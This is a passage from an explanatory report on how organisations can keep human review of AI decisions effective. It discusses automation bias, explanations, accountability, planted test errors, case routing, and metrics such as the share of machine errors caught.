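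The driver had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had given her a job in which inattention was predictable. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, removing the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching the road.

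Critics of Elish's idea can reply that a person who has accepted a safety role should answer for neglecting it, and that machines can also shield people from blame. Kentucky's bail judges may have used a recommendation this way. A machine can shield some people and expose others to blame, because a judge can point to an official policy that others wrote, while a junior reviewer usually can't. The bank lending experiments support Elish's concern, since having an AI teammate increased the blame a person received.

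The five conditions offer a fair way to assign blame. If an official had the evidence, time, competence and authority to correct an error, and no reason to fear doing so, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for missing it. If she had 60 seconds to review evidence that took four minutes to read, whoever set the caseload is mainly responsible.

### Making people think before they accept

One remedy is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to change one ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to request it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still followed some. People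 gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefits were greater for those who enjoy thinking hard.

Later results have been less encouraging. In the alien-medicine experiments, having to answer first seemed to help mainly the people who were prone to accepting bad advice. An office could therefore require answering first only of reviewers whose records show they need it.

It also matters which choice requires the effort, as Beck and colleagues found with emissions figures. The benefits office makes disagreeing harder by requiring a written reason only for reversals. It could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of both approvals and reversals, which would remove that incentive to agree.

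### Explanations

Explaining a machine's advice may not help reviewers judge it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on people who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. They received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were on their own. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

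AI systems now write much more fluent explanations, which could make this worse. These explanations may have contributed to the missed attacks in Microsoft's phishing trial. Rajhans's small test on security alerts suggests that showing what would have changed the AI's recommendation works better than a short written reason.

An explanation helps if it gives the reviewer something she can check. "A payment of £900 on 3 March that isn't on the claim form" gives her a specific payment to look up, while "High risk because of undeclared income" only restates the software's conclusion. The screenshots in the university security team's reports were useful for the same reason. But a reviewer who checks only what the software flags will miss anything it failed to flag.

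### Holding people accountable

Accountability can help, depending on what people have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students using a simulated cockpit that they would have to justify their performance. Automation bias fell among those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This did not happen in the earlier experiment on airline pilots.

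Pressure alone can backfire, as it did with the freelancers who became less accurate when an employer could see how much they relied on an AI. A manager who publishes how often each official agrees with the software might get the same result. Reviewing whether decisions were correct gives officials a reason to follow good advice and reject bad advice, but the office must find out which decisions were correct.

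### Planting test errors

Airports face a similar problem with baggage screeners, who may work for years without seeing a bomb. The screening machines therefore sometimes add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the screener doesn't respond, the machine reveals that the weapon was a test.

The method addresses people's known tendency to miss rare targets. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Follow-up work by Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly changed people's decision threshold, not their ability to see the object. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets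 became rare again.

Planted errors could do the same for people who check a very accurate machine. Suppose the benefits software improves until it is wrong in only one case in 200, so the official sees two or three errors a day. Ten planted errors a day would give her several times as many errors to find and take up about 2 per cent of her caseload. The office would have to make sure that no planted decision ever reached a claimant. It should also expect her to reverse more correct decisions, because the tests would make her more suspicious.

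The planted errors need to resemble the real ones. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study were much better at catching wrong digits than at catching errors they could spot only if they understood the accounting rules, so an office that planted only wrong digits would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The evidence from airports and laboratories makes planting errors a promising remedy, but there is much less evidence from people who review AI decisions at work.

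### Sending only some cases to people

If there isn't time to check every case properly, software can pick the ones that most need a person. Suppose it directed the official at the benefits office to 60 cases containing half of the day's 24 errors. She would then examine 12 errors in the same working day instead of about three.

In *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (2025), Eisemann and colleagues studied the use of AI in routine breast cancer screening in Germany. The software marked some examinations as normal and warned radiologists when they called an examination normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and didn't call back more women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in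 ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the study supports using AI to direct radiologists' attention, but not removing them from the easy cases.

Routing only uncertain cases to a person misses those where the machine is confidently wrong. Checking a random sample of the unrouted cases would show how often this happens and help an organisation decide whether to let software close cases automatically. Sampling wouldn't satisfy the ICO's standard, which requires meaningful human involvement in each decision, so a British organisation that routes cases would have to treat the rest as solely automated and give the people affected the right to contest the result.

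### Oversight as a job

Remedies that work in a half-hour experiment may not last in a job that people do every week. In the 2025 workshops by Faas and colleagues, 12 people with experience marking students' work had 20 minutes to oversee 82 answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they found this frustrating and realised they couldn't finish. One said, "You still had to read everything".

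They then proposed more selective methods, such as checking answers with full or zero marks, or students who had narrowly failed. Two of the four groups designed a screen without a button to accept or reject each answer, so that people wouldn't slip back into marking all of them. That may be a better use of 20 minutes, but if an answer keeps the machine's mark unless somebody intervenes, the person is supervising the marking ("on the loop") rather than approving each mark ("in the loop").

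A longer study suggests that even a light workload can become tedious. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 university students with statistics. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the AI's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

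In week nine, the researchers let tutors filter the conversations, share interesting ones and message students. They also used the tutors' comments to change the AI's instructions for the first time. Tutors liked choosing conversations, and all but one gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood the task and their effect on it. But they still doubted that their work mattered. The researchers concluded that a better screen can't make up for a missing connection between an overseer's corrections and the system's behaviour.

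The tutors also disagreed about what the AI should do. One noticed having treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat but not in another. Without an agreed standard, nobody can test a reviewer's competence or say whether a reversal was right. Both studies were small and concerned students' coursework, and they recorded how people approached the work, not how many errors they found. They are useful mainly as a warning that a reviewer's motivation can decline even when the workload is manageable.

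### What an organisation should record

Three figures show whether a human check is working:

share of machine errors caught = machine errors that the person reversed / all machine errors

share of correct outputs wrongly reversed = correct outputs that the person reversed / all correct outputs

time per case = how long the person spent on each decision, recorded separately for approvals and reversals

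Most organisations can more easily count how often reviewers overrule the machine, but that figure is ambiguous. The table shows three invented offices that each handle 10,000 yes-or-no cases and overrule the machine in 200 of them.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 200 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 200 (100%) | 150 (15%) | 10 (20%) |
| Correct outputs wrongly reversed | 0 | 50 | 190 |
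| Reversals | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 900 | 230 |

Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 2 per cent, but Office A's reviewers make no mistakes, Office B's miss most of a poor machine's errors, and Office C's make an excellent machine's decisions worse. A low rate could mean that the machine is good, that the reviewers are inattentive, or that they are afraid to disagree. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, especially if the software or the workload has just changed.

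To calculate the first two figures, an organisation needs to know which decisions were right. It can ask a second person to decide a sample of cases again, with plenty of time and without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's decision. Reversals are rare, so it makes sense to check all of them along with a random sample of approvals.

Suppose an office's reviewers reverse the machine's decision in 200 of 10,000 cases, and the office finds that 120 of those reversals were right and 80 were wrong. It then checks 500 of the 9,800 approvals and finds 25 errors, or 5 per cent, so the reviewers probably missed about 490 errors in all. The machine therefore made about 610 errors, and the reviewers caught 120 of them, or 20 per cent. They also wrongly reversed 80 of about 9,390 correct outputs, or 0.9 per cent. Because the estimate depends on 25 errors in a sample, the true share caught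 could plausibly be from 14 to 26 per cent. The office can put these figures into the break-even formula to see whether the check is worth keeping.

Planting errors is an easier way to estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If she catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. If she catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent.

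An average time per case can hide the problem. The official at the benefits office averages 60 seconds, but she spends 30 seconds on seven cases out of eight and four and a half minutes on the eighth. A log of whether she opened the bank statements before each decision would show this directly, and would help provide the record of human involvement that the ICO's draft recommends. The log should be used to judge the caseload as well as the official, because if she were graded on it, she could open every file without reading any.
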